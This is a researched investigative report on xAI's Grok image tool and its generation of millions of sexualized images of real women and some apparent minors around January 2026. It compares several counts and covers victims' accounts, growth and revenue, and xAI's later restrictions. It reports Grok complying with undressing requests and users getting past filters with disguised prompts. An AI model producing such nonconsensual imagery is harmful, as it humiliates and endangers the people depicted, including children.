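xAI acknowledged in the framework that the expected benefits of a release may outweigh the risks a particular test finds. That is a reasonable principle, and its example was a hacking tool that would help trusted defenders more than attackers. Nothing comparable is known for the image tools. Neither Siddiqui and colleagues nor Kim mention a formal assessment in which someone estimated how often people would misuse image editing and compared the harm with the expected growth.

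xAI could easily have made a rough assessment. If 10 million people tried the edit button, one in a thousand wanted to undress someone, and each of those made ten requests, Grok would receive 100,000 such requests. A guardrail that stopped 90 percent of them would still let through 10,000 pictures, while one that stopped only 10 percent would let through 90,000. These figures are invented, but xAI had better ones because its workers had been seeing undressing requests since the spring.

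Managers would have had reasons to hesitate over adding guardrails. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that software can scan an image for children and make the AI more cautious, but that such guardrails slow down responses, use more computing and sometimes reject harmless requests. All of these can annoy users, which matters to a company trying to catch up with ChatGPT. Kim says Ba indicated that he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly, though Kim reports the remark in connection with a coding model.

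The public evidence suggests only that xAI pursued growth through frequent meetings and a metric that Musk championed, while a few overstretched people handled the risk of sexual images and had no known numerical target. Under those conditions, xAI could easily have put growth ahead of reducing that risk without anyone formally deciding to.

### Hiring after the scandal

In early 2026 xAI began to rebuild its safety staff. Siddiqui and colleagues report that it tried to recruit more people for the AI safety team and advertised for a manager to handle its response to law enforcement. It also sought someone to build models to detect and deal with abuse, spam and threats to child safety. These jobs covered much of what X's safety teams had warned about, and they suggest that xAI knew it had too few people for the work. The Post doesn't say how many people xAI hired, so it is unclear whether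 the jobs were filled.

Two of the managers who had heard Kim's warnings soon left. The Daily Beast's *Musk’s Hitler-Loving Chatbot Maker Hit by Exodus of Top Staff* described Ba, who departed in February, as xAI's research and safety lead. If that description is accurate, xAI had put safety under the man Kim accuses of calling it useless. Zhang, who had overseen the image generation product, announced his departure on March 12. Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported that Musk wrote the same day that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. He did not say in that post whether he meant its approach to safety.

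Castillo Madrid's answer to Menin indicates that the company still had a safety team in October 2026 or had re-established one by then. It is not publicly known how large the team is or whether it can stop a release.

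## How many sexualized images did Grok make?

Grok's account on X posted about 3 million sexualized images between December 29, 2025, and January 8, 2026, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that researches online hate and disinformation. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children. Other researchers' counts from around the same time ranged from one image a minute to thousands an hour, partly because they used different definitions and saw different amounts of what Grok posted.

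### The estimate of 3 million

CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the more than 4.6 million that Grok had publicly posted on X, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), and used an AI tool to sort them. A photorealistic picture counted as sexualized if it showed a person in a sexual position or situation, a person in "underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing," or sexual fluids, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. CCDH also manually reviewed images to confirm that people appeared to be under 18, as Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images* reported.

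The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results. CCDH classed 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images, or 65 percent, as sexualized, and 101 of those appeared to show children. Each sampled image stands for about 231 on X, so the estimated totals are 3,002,712 sexualized images and 23,338 that appeared to show children. Over eleven days, that averages about 11,400 sexualized images an hour, and one that appeared to show a child about every 41 seconds.

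Chance hardly affects the main figure because the sample is so large. The 95 percent margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images either way. The figure for children is much less certain because it depends on only 101 pictures. Allowing for chance, that total could be between about 19,000 and 28,000, or one picture every 34 to 50 seconds.

Mistakes by the AI tool could change the estimate by more than the margin of error. If the tool caught every sexualized image but also wrongly flagged one in ten of the others, the true share would be 61 percent and the total would be about 180,000 lower, a difference six times the margin of error. A person's age is even harder to judge than whether an image is sexualized.

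CCDH is also a campaigning group with a history of conflict with Musk, which is a good reason to look for a count by someone else. Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and his appeal was pending in January 2026.

### The New York Times's count

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated the number of sexualized images in a New York Times article, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They took the total number of images from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X. Tweet Binder's data showed that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the nine days before.

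The reporters then ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, all from January 1 to 7. They used one model to detect women and the other to classify pictures as sexual or not, and they checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41 percent of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women, and they called this estimate conservative.

The Times's figure is far below CCDH's because it leaves out men and children. Almost two million of CCDH's images showed women, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, which is close to the Times's count. Most of the remaining million presumably showed men, since CCDH counted swimwear on anyone. Both teams used AI to classify the images and could have made similar mistakes. But they used separate methods and reached similar counts of women, so it is hard to dismiss the 3 million as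 a campaign group's exaggeration.

### Why did another count find 6,700 an hour?

Genevieve Oh, a social media and deepfake researcher, analyzed the images Grok's account posted on X over 24 hours from January 5 to 6. She found about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying," according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). At that rate, Grok would have posted about 1.8 million such images in 11 days. CCDH's hourly average is 70 percent higher.

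Both counts covered only images that Grok posted on X, not those from its separate app and website. Their definitions differ, but probably not in a way that explains the gap. Oh calculated that 85 percent of Grok's images were sexualized, compared with CCDH's 65 percent, so she does not seem to have applied a stricter standard.

The two counts differ most in how many images of any kind they found. If Oh's 85 percent applies to the same day, Grok posted about 7,900 images an hour, whereas CCDH's total implies an average of 17,500. January 5–6 may have been slower than the days around it, though this is less likely because Nikita Bier, X's head of product, wrote on January 6 that a four-day surge had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. Oh may have collected only some of the images, or users and X may have deleted some before she could collect them. Bloomberg's article does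 not describe her collection method, so the gap remains unexplained.

Oh also found that the other top five websites for such content averaged 79 new undressing images an hour. If that was their combined output, Grok made about 85 times as many. If it was the average for each site, Grok made about 17 times as many as all five together.

### Smaller samples

The earliest estimates were much lower because they covered only part of what Grok was posting. Indicator reported that the AI detection company Copyleaks found roughly one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute on December 31 in the stream of images it could observe. Copyleaks called its estimate conservative.

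On January 2, Reuters reporters reviewed ten minutes of public requests to Grok, starting around midday in New York. They found 102 attempts to put people in bikinis, according to *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026). Grok fully complied with at least 21 and partly complied with seven more, for example by showing a woman in underwear but not going as far as the user asked. Those 28 cases are 27 percent of the attempts, far below the 90 percent that the former worker on Grok's image generator estimated.

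The two figures conflict less than they seem to. Most of the requests were gone from X within 90 minutes, so some of Grok's replies may have disappeared before the reporters saw them. The worker's estimate also covered many months. But nobody can tell from ten minutes of requests on one day how often Grok complied overall, and Reuters said it could not determine the full scale of the surge.

The table shows how much the hourly rate depends on what each group counted.

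| Count | Period | What it counted | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | Sexualized images of anyone | 11,400 |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | Sexualized images of women | 8,300 |
| Oh | 24 hours, January 5–6 | Suggestive or "nudifying" images | 6,700 |
| Reuters | 10 minutes, January 2 | Bikini requests that Grok fully or partly fulfilled | 168 |
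| Copyleaks | December 31 | Nonconsensual sexualized images in the stream it observed | 60 |

AI Forensics, a nonprofit based in Paris, measured sexualized images as a share of Grok's output instead of as a rate. Its report *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud 2026) covers 20,000 images that Grok posted between December 25 and January 1 at the request of about 8,500 users. Google's Gemini model classified 53 percent of them as showing someone in "minimal attire," such as underwear or a bikini. Bouchaud confirmed the proportions by examining 100 images, but a check that small could easily miss an error of several percentage points. The group's follow-up, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics 2026), put the share below 10 percent on January 13–14, after X had begun to restrict the tool.

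Gemini also labeled 2 percent of the images, about 400, as showing someone 18 or younger. This is not a count of sexualized children, because many of these pictures were innocent and the category includes 18-year-olds, who are adults. Bouchaud went through these images by hand and found 30 that showed young or very young women and girls in minimal attire.

Those 30 pictures make up 0.15 percent of AI Forensics' sample, compared with 0.5 percent of CCDH's. Chance is unlikely to explain a threefold difference. CCDH used a broader definition that included poses and fluids, and most of its images came from later in the surge, when users may have been asking for different things. AI Forensics did not claim its collection was representative, so CCDH's random sample is the better basis for a total. But the difference is another reason to treat 23,000 as a rough figure.

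### How many were nonconsensual or illegal?

CCDH did not examine users' prompts, so, as Engadget pointed out, it could not separate edits of real people's photos from pictures Grok made entirely from text. Some of the 3 million images may show people who don't exist. Others may show adults who asked for the edit themselves, or who were already wearing a swimsuit in the original photo when someone had Grok change the background.

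These distinctions often got lost. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, calls all 3 million images nonconsensual. CCDH's figures do not support that, and nobody has published a reliable count of how many were NCII.

Still, the number was probably very large. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. About 95 percent were replies, and in 97.5 percent of those the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. At least a quarter of the mentions were requests for images, but the figures also include people who only wanted Grok to answer a question. AI Forensics later described all 50,000 as image requests, contradicting its first report. Even so, the figures show that people mostly used Grok under other people's posts. Women's complaints and the requests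 that reporters read leave little doubt that many of those users wanted sexualized images.

A nonconsensual picture may still be legal, depending on what it shows and which laws apply. *Grok'd*, from the Centre for Information Resilience, says Britain's Online Safety Act makes it a crime to share AI-made images that expose someone's breasts, buttocks or genitals without consent, including through underwear or transparent clothing. A transparent bikini would therefore count more clearly than an ordinary one. An EU directive on violence against women focuses on images that make someone appear to be engaged in sexual activity, so a plain bikini edit would fall outside its wording. So would a picture that removed a Muslim woman's hijab, which AI Forensics gives as an example of harm that laws about explicit images miss.

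Similarly, CCDH estimated that Grok made 23,000 sexualized images of apparent children, but it is not known how many of them a court would treat as CSAM. Whether a picture of a child in a bikini meets the legal definition depends on the country and on details such as the pose. The estimate also does not by itself refute Musk's statement that he was not aware of any naked images of minors, since a sexualized image need not show nudity. But his statement was a poor answer to the complaints, because most of them were about pictures of partly clothed people.

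The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child protection organization, had more direct evidence of CSAM. Its analysts found sexualized and topless images of girls aged 11 to 13 that had apparently been made with Grok Imagine, and judged them to be CSAM under British law. Users of a dark web forum had boasted about making such images with the tool, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026).

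### What the public counts missed

The totals include Grok Imagine's pictures only if Grok's account on X posted them. Outsiders can find what people make on the separate app and website only when someone shares a link, so they cannot draw a random sample.

WIRED's *Grok Is Generating Sexual Content Far More Graphic Than What's on X* describes a cache of about 1,200 Grok Imagine links, about 800 of which still contained pictures or videos. These included naked people having sex, real celebrities in sexual scenes, and sexual violence. Some videos may have shown minors. AI Forensics separately analyzed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sex. It also flagged material to French regulators, including images of people it suspected were minors.

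These samples show that Grok could make such material, but they are little evidence of how common it was. The links dated back as far as August 2025 and came from a deepfake pornography forum, whose members are not typical users and had little reason to post harmless images there. WIRED's later reporting on shared Grok links, summarized in IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, also found explicit videos of women who appeared to be synthetic rather than real.

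The public counts also missed images that disappeared before researchers could collect them. They mostly covered a few weeks around New Year, although people had been using Grok to undress women since May. Because of these gaps, Grok's total is higher than 3 million, but it is impossible to estimate how much higher from public data.

The published counts also don't measure how many different people Grok undressed. Ten strangers might each alter the same photo, or one user might ask for ten versions of it.

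### Who did users target?

Women made up 81 percent of the people in minimal attire in Bouchaud's sample. Across all the pictures, Gemini estimated a median age of 22.5 for women and 31.5 for men. It classified 92 percent of the women as under 30, compared with 40 percent of the men. An error of a year or two in these estimates would not eliminate a difference this large.

Most targets do not seem to have been famous. Gemini could identify a public figure in only 6 percent of the images. The most common were Donald Trump, Musk and four footballers, so even this group is a poor guide to which women users undressed. CCDH's sample also included sexualized images of Taylor Swift, Kamala Harris and Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister. Conger and colleagues found influencers, musicians and actresses alongside women who seemed to be everyday users.

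Ordinary people have become common targets elsewhere too. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examined 24,105 explicit AI-made images and videos from the anonymous forum 4chan over 41 days in early 2026. About 56 percent showed people who were not celebrities, compared with less than 5 percent in earlier studies. The paper counted influencers with more than 10,000 followers as celebrities, a much wider definition than whether Gemini could recognize the person, so its figure can't be compared directly with the one for Grok. It attributes the shift to newer tools that need less skill and only one photo of the target, which could also explain the Grok finding.

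Users asked Grok to sexualize women more often than men. CIR collected 1,625 requests for edits from one hour on January 7, 1,168 about women and 457 about men. It classed 98 percent of the requests about women as sexualized, compared with 66 percent of those about men. Users more often wanted to make men look fat, childish or ridiculous, or to turn them into racial caricatures such as a "terrorist." Because CIR searched for keywords, its sample exaggerates how much of Grok's use was abusive, but it is still useful for comparing requests about men and women. More than half of the requests used similar or repeated wording, which a simple input filter could have caught.

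Most of the people making requests were apparently men. Bouchaud found that 83 percent of the faces in their profile pictures looked male, and about the same share of the first names in their usernames were typically male. But only 30 percent of the profile pictures showed a face and only 27 percent of the usernames included a first name, so the share of men could be different among the other users.

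Some of the targets were teenagers. Bouchaud describes girls who posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for harmless edits, such as showing them as ballerinas. Male users then replied with sexual or degrading requests about the same pictures, and Grok complied in every example Bouchaud lists.

In other cases, users chose a target because of something painful in her life. Indicator reported that Grok accepted a request to put a Holocaust survivor in a bikini with swastikas on it. Grok also put a bikini on the body of Renée Good, whom an immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis on January 7.

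### What victims described

On New Year's Eve, Julie Yukari, a 31-year-old musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photo of herself in a red dress, in bed with her cat. The next day she saw users asking Grok to put her in a bikini. She ignored them because she assumed Grok would refuse. Soon nearly naked pictures of her were circulating on X, and when she protested, other users asked for more explicit ones. She told Reuters that she felt shame "for a body that is not even mine."

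An influencer known as BBJess had a similar experience. She told Bloomberg that websites had finally begun removing older undressed images of her when Grok's users started making new ones, and that the posts got worse when she defended herself. Complaining drew attention to the photo, and anyone who saw the complaint could ask Grok for another edit, so some women risked attracting more images by objecting.

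Reporting the images did not reliably help either. Maddie, a 23-year-old student preparing for medical school, had posted a picture of herself with her boyfriend at a bar. One stranger had Grok remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and another had it replace the bikini with dental floss. She and her friends reported the images but got no response. When she reported a different post by one of the users, X replied that it had found no violation. The images were still up when Bloomberg published its article. Maddie said she felt "hopeless, helpless and just disgusted," and asked to remain anonymous because she worried about her job prospects.

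Of the 101 pictures of children in CCDH's sample, 29 were still public on January 15, Gilmour (2026) reports in *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*. One was a selfie a girl had taken before school, edited to put her in a bikini. CCDH also found that after a post disappeared, anyone with the picture's URL could often still view it.

Some of the abuse was violent as well as sexual. Ashley St. Clair, who is suing xAI, told Siddiqui and colleagues about images showing her bent over in dental floss and set on fire. Mikomi, a costume performer who posts erotica, found pictures of herself in fetish outfits and with her body contorted. One user who knew she had survived cancer asked Grok to make her bald.

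Mikomi chose to publish sexual pictures of herself, and some users took that as permission to make more of her. She posted a notice that she did not consent to Grok's edits and tried blocking its account, but neither worked. She could have avoided the abuse by leaving X, but she depended on it for her work. "What am I supposed to do?" she asked. "You want me to lose my job?"

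## Did the looser rules bring xAI users, and what did they cost?

Grok became much more popular while xAI was loosening its limits, but most of that growth came before January 2026, and the January gain disappeared within months. In early January, with the undressing scandal in the news, Grok rose from dozens of places below ChatGPT to the top ten in Apple's ranking of free iPhone apps. Sensor Tower, a research firm cited by Siddiqui and colleagues, found that Grok's average daily downloads worldwide were 72 percent higher from January 1 to 19 than on the same days in December. Musk boasted on X that Grok was reaching number one "in one country after another" and said heavy use was slowing its replies.

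The rise was much larger over a longer period. Grok's share of the chatbot app market grew from 1.6 percent in January 2025 to 15.2 percent a year later, according to Apptopia, another research firm (Fortune, 2026). These are shares of daily users, probably only in the United States, because Apptopia's January figure for ChatGPT, 45.3 percent, fits the US trend in its report *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026) but is far below the global one. The market grew by 152 percent over the year, according to the same report. If that also refers to daily users, Grok had about 24 times as many as a year earlier.

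But Grok already had 12 percent of the market in December. Of the 13.6 points it gained over the year, 10.4 came before January, so the scandal cannot explain most of the rise. xAI's looser rules still might explain it, because the company had released its companions in July and Grok Imagine in August. Monthly figures for that summer would show whether Grok's share jumped after either release or was already climbing.

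### What else could explain the rise?

xAI gave people plenty of other reasons to try Grok in 2025. It released new models in July and November, added video generation and made Grok Imagine free. Someone who wanted to animate a holiday photo at no cost raised the download count as much as someone who wanted to undress a stranger.

Google's Gemini also gained 10.5 points of market share that year, without a comparable scandal. Apptopia pointed to Google's ability to offer Gemini through Android and its search engine. Musk had a similar advantage in X, where he could put Grok in front of hundreds of millions of people.

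New models alone may not have brought Grok many users. xAI released Grok 4.5, its largest model, in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), but Meta AI was the only chatbot whose share of US daily users rose that month, according to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). One release in a weak month proves little, but it is a reason to doubt that earlier models alone explain Grok's growth.

Many people get new phones at Christmas, which probably helped Grok in January but should have helped every chatbot. Grok's share rose by about three points, so it was also growing faster than its rivals.

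News coverage is the hardest cause to separate from the looser rules, because the sexual images produced the coverage. Siddiqui and colleagues link Grok's jump in the rankings to the attention the controversy brought. Presumably some new users came to make such images and others came out of curiosity.

Downloads are also a poor measure of the undressing trend, because people on X could have Grok edit a photo without installing anything. Around New Year, the number of images Grok produced on X rose about fourteenfold, while downloads of its app less than doubled. On January 9, X began letting only paying subscribers request images in replies. This gave people who wanted free edits a reason to get the app, so the restriction may have caused some of the downloads.

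### Which data would settle it?

xAI could answer much of the question from its own records. It knows what new users asked for first, so it could count how many began with a sexual request, a companion or a piece of homework. It could then check how many people in each group were still using Grok a month later and how many had paid.

Outsiders could estimate the rules' effect on downloads by comparing countries. In mid-January, X said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing where such images were illegal. If downloads then fell by 40 percent in countries with the block and by 30 percent in similar countries without it (both figures are invented), the block might explain the ten-point difference, because fading news coverage and other worldwide causes would have affected both groups. The comparison would work only if the block actually prevented those edits.

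Downloads are a poor measure of whether users stay, because an app store counts a person who deletes Grok the same evening just like one who uses it for a year. The number of daily users is roughly the number of newcomers per day multiplied by the number of days an average newcomer uses the app. With 600,000 newcomers a day, xAI would eventually have 12 million daily users if each used Grok on 20 days, but only 1.2 million if they came out of curiosity and used it on two. Daily user counts also don't show how many people would pay.

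### What happened after January?

Grok's gains soon faded. Aaj News' *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026) reports that Grok ranked second among chatbot apps worldwide in January but had fallen behind Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek by April, according to Similarweb, a firm that estimates app and website use. JFeed, using estimates from AppMagic, reported an even steeper fall in downloads. Blacker (2026) described Grok as "not hot" in a July brief.

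| Measure | Firm | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of daily users, probably US | Apptopia | 15.2% in January | 8.7% in June |
| World rank by daily app users | Similarweb | Second in January | Fifth in April |
| Daily app users worldwide | Similarweb | 13.9 million in March | 12.2 million in April |
| Monthly downloads | AppMagic | Over 20 million in January | About 8.3 million in April |

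If Sensor Tower's 72 percent held for all of January, AppMagic's figure implies about 12 million downloads in December. April's total would then be well below the level before the scandal. This check is rough because it combines two firms' estimates, but it is consistent with Apptopia's data, in which Grok's share was lower in June than the 12 percent it had in December.

Some of the fall in Grok's share may be due to Meta AI. In January, all chatbots other than ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok together had only 14.3 percent of the market. In June, Meta AI alone had 15 percent, so either it had grown very quickly or Apptopia had begun to include it. But Blacker found that the number of daily Grok users in the US had also fallen, by 28.2 percent since April.

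A weaker market explains even less of the decline. By August, daily use of the leading chatbots other than Microsoft's Copilot was 13.9 percent below its May peak, according to Apptopia. Use of Grok had started falling earlier, while the market was still growing.

SpaceX acknowledged in its June prospectus that Grok had had periods of lower downloads and activity. It attributed such swings to competitors' new models, the timing of product updates and changes in users' behavior. It did not mention another obvious possible cause, the fading of the undressing trend.

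The users leaving Grok were casual ones, according to Blacker. About 57 percent of those who remained were "high-frequency" users, the second-highest proportion among the major chatbots. One would expect this if many of the newcomers had been curious and a smaller group had become attached. An average of Musk's "user active seconds" could therefore have risen even as Grok's user base shrank.

Grok does not seem to have led its rivals in time spent, even at its peak. In January, Claude's users averaged 34.7 minutes a day in the app, and Copilot's came second with 27.2, Blacker wrote. If the list included Grok, its users averaged less than 27.2 minutes. These figures leave out conversations with Grok on X, so they don't fully match what Musk wanted to measure.

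### Subscriptions and advertising

The financial results are harder to interpret because SpaceX reports Grok's revenue together with X's. Zeff and Dave (2026) wrote in the WIRED article *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* that subscription revenue from the two services rose by $365 million in 2025 and by $177 million in the first quarter of 2026. If the second figure compares with a year earlier, it was nearly twice the average quarterly increase in 2025, which was $91 million.

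The subscription figures are the best financial evidence for xAI's approach, but they don't show why people subscribed. Of 6.3 million paying subscribers, 4.4 million paid for X and 1.9 million for Grok. Some may have signed up because X had just limited image requests in replies to paying users, a change critics described as making money from the abuse.

Grok's subscription revenue was also small compared with the cost of running an AI company. At the US starting price of $10 a month, 1.9 million subscribers would bring in about $228 million a year, though the total could be higher because some people choose more expensive plans, or lower because of discounts. X and xAI together had an operating loss of more than $6.3 billion in 2025. Even if every subscriber had come for sexual content, $228 million would be less than 4 percent of that loss.

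Advertising sales fell by $100 million in the first quarter of 2026. SpaceX called the drop temporary and blamed an overhaul of its tools for advertisers. The public figures do not show how many advertisers left because of the sexual content, but companies had an obvious reason to keep their brands away from images of undressed women, and the prospectus lists an advertiser backlash among the risks of Grok's less restricted modes.

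The AI unit, which includes X, took in $818 million that quarter. That was about a third less than Twitter alone had once made in a quarter, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). It was barely above the unit's 2025 quarterly average of $800 million, even though the quarter included Grok's busiest month. The comparison is a little unfair because advertisers usually spend less after Christmas, but the January surge did not transform the business.

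X's monthly users rose from 520 million in December 2025 to 550 million in March 2026, according to company figures in Social Media Today. But Platformer's *Are the Twitter clones in trouble?* described outside estimates from Apptopia in which use of X and its imitators was trending down. Both could be right, because the number of monthly users can rise while people use the network less.

The AI unit's revenue grew rapidly later in the year, mainly because SpaceX was renting out computers. SiliconANGLE reported second-quarter revenue of $2.56 billion, including $1.6 billion from cloud services. The other $960 million, from advertising, subscriptions and other sources, was about 30 percent more than the unit's total revenue a year earlier. In the third quarter, revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion. In *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, Gerut (2026) attributed the increase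 to computing leases, Grok and the purchase of the coding tool Cursor, but gave no separate figure for Grok.

### What does the $530 million cover?

SpaceX told investors in May 2026 that it had set aside $530 million for possible losses in legal disputes. This is the largest cost anyone has linked to Grok's images, but at most part of it relates to them. Zeff and Dave wrote that "some" of the losses could come from complaints about sexualized images.

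SpaceX gave the reserve as of December 2025, and the surge in undressing requests began on the last day of that month. Accountants can factor in later information about events that had already happened, but most of the January images did not yet exist. Much of the money is therefore probably for older disputes.

By August the amount had fallen to $354 million, according to SpaceX's first quarterly report as a public company, cited in MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). Swift (2026), in *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*, listed disputes over privacy, patents and content moderation alongside Grok's deepfakes. SpaceX may have paid some claims or changed its estimates, so the drop does not mean that the image cases had become less serious.

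The images could also cost far more than the reserve. The August sum covers only losses that are "probable and reasonably estimable." A new lawsuit whose outcome lawyers cannot predict may add nothing to it, even if the company later loses. SpaceX says in its prospectus that it carries less insurance than many other companies, so it may have to pay more of any award itself.

### What the prospectus says about Grok's modes

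In its prospectus, SpaceX says it designed features such as Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode to produce "more candid, direct, or less reserved or irreverent outputs." It says they give users more flexibility and control, but warns that they also bring "heightened risks," including explicit content and nonconsensual or exploitative imagery.

SpaceX also tells investors that new laws could force it to restrict or discontinue the less constrained modes. Apple or Google could also remove its apps from their stores for breaking store rules, which would cut off the downloads that Musk had been celebrating. As The Star noted, US law requires companies to disclose risks like these, and doing so helps protect them from later claims. The warnings therefore don't mean that SpaceX expects these outcomes, but they make it hard for the company to claim that it didn't foresee the danger.

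### Fines, lost markets and departures

In these warnings, SpaceX describes fines over the images as possible, but says that losing access to certain markets "has occurred in the past." It does not say how much revenue it lost when three Asian countries temporarily blocked Grok in January.

European fines could be much larger. Ireland's data protection regulator opened an inquiry in February 2026 into Grok's use of personal data on X, and EU privacy law allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. The maximum would be $128 million for X and xAI alone, which had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025. If regulators count all of SpaceX, which had $18.67 billion, the merger raised the maximum to about $747 million. Actual fines are often far below the maximum.

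xAI also lost many senior people. By the end of March, after the safety departures in December, none of the researchers who had founded xAI with Musk remained. SOC Investment Group, which represents shareholders, complained that SpaceX had left the co-founders' exodus out of its filing, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Paperwork Draws Disclosure Scrutiny* (2026). The group argued that the departures should have prompted an analysis of what xAI's assets were worth. They were a real cost, but the founders left during mergers and reorganizations, and there is little evidence that sexual content drove most of them out.

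### Did the bet pay off?

Whether xAI made or lost money on the looser rules depends on what share of Grok's subscribers they brought in and what share of the $530 million reserve is for Grok's images. Neither share is known. If the rules brought in a quarter of subscribers, those people would pay about $57 million a year at the starting price. xAI would need more than nine years of those payments to cover the reserve if all of it were for Grok's images, but less than one year if only a tenth of it were. These calculations leave out the cost of computing, the fall in advertising and any harm to the people in the pictures.

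Musk wanted Grok to be popular, though, and xAI had some success with that. Even after its decline, Grok's share of the US market in June was more than five times what it had been in January 2025. SpaceX reported 117 million monthly Grok users in March 2026, up from 64 million the previous September. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 700 million to more than 900 million in roughly the same period. That was about 11 times Grok's monthly figure at the start and about eight times at the end, although the gap in absolute numbers widened.

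The looser rules probably contributed to that growth, since companions and spicy mode were among the few things Grok offered that its main rivals did not. The argument that xAI needed the riskiest part, the public editing of strangers' photographs, is much weaker, because Grok had gained most of its market share before X added the edit button and the extra users in January did not stay.

SpaceX's AI unit found a far bigger source of income in renting out SpaceX's data centers. Anthropic, whose Claude overtook Grok in the spring, agreed to pay $15 billion a year to use them, Zeff and Dave reported. That is about 66 times what Grok's subscribers would pay in a year at the starting price.

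## What limits did xAI add in 2026, and did they work?

xAI put its first technical limits on Grok's image tool on January 8, 2026, eleven days after it began treating the pictures as a crisis. The dates come from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). X and xAI told the office that they started their crisis protocol on December 28, the day Grok's account apologized for a picture of two girls, aged about 12 to 16, in sexualized clothing. They searched for offending posts and acted against some users. But the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of 3 million sexualized images covers December 29 to January 8, so Grok posted nearly all of them while the protocol was running.

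By then people could get images from Grok in four ways. They could tag Grok's account on X and get a public reply, press the edit button on someone's picture, use a private Grok tab inside X, or go to the separate app and website. Results from the tab, app and website stayed private unless the user shared a link. According to the Canadian office, the edit button sent users to Grok's website, where they could download the picture or post it on X, although early press reports said X posted the edits as replies. xAI ran Grok Imagine behind all four, so closing one left the same model available through the others.

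### The January 9 paywall

Grok's account announced on January 9 that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers," according to eWeek's *Grok Restricts Image Generation After Backlash Over Explicit AI Imagery*, but xAI had only stopped nonsubscribers from getting images in Grok's public replies. They could still use the edit button and, as TechSpot (2026) pointed out, the app and website. On January 14 X said again that only subscribers could create or edit images, but The Washington Times (2026) found that the edit button still worked for free users the following afternoon.

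The argument for charging was that X holds subscribers' names and card details, so anyone who made illegal content would be easier to trace. That might deter people from making CSAM, but it does much less to prevent humiliating bikini pictures that are legal where the user lives.

Still, the paywall probably did some good. Based on X's subscriber numbers in March, it stopped about 99 percent of users from having Grok post pictures directly under women's posts. Users could still make such pictures in the app, but fewer strangers would see the results and copy the request. The paywall also required no advance in AI, and X could have added it when Grok began editing photos in public.

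Nolan (2026) reported that lawmakers and victims called the change "insulting" and "not effective." Futurism (2026) objected that paying subscribers could still undress people. But xAI told the Canadian office that on January 8 it had also stopped Grok's account from answering anyone's requests for sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people. AI Forensics measured a sharp drop in pictures of people in minimal attire by mid-January, which gives xAI's claim some support. But the paywall had also changed who could ask, so the drop doesn't show how well the block worked.

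### What Musk said Grok would allow

Musk at first put the responsibility on users. On January 3 he wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On January 14 he said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero." By then the Internet Watch Foundation's report of topless images of girls was in the news, though Musk may not have seen it, and his companies had been investigating for more than two weeks.

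Much of the abuse could have continued even if Grok had followed Musk's two rules, which were to obey local law and, in the United States, to limit nudity to the upper bodies of imaginary adults. The typical January picture showed a real woman edited into a bikini, which wasn't nudity, and in many places the law didn't cover it.

Musk blamed "adversarial hacking" of prompts for anything that got past the limits and said xAI fixed such bugs immediately. X and xAI likewise told the Canadian office that "adversarial users" had disguised their requests in innocent-looking language. Some users had, but hacking doesn't explain every case. According to NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes*, in January people needed only to upload a photo and ask for a bikini in plain words.

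### The January 14 announcement

Later on January 14, X's safety team announced two further limits, quoted in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). X said it had taken technical measures to stop Grok's account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis for all users, including subscribers. X also said it would "geoblock" images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar attire, both from Grok's account and in the private tab, "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal." A geoblock applies different rules depending on where a user appears to be. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, xAI was to geoblock such images in the Grok app too.

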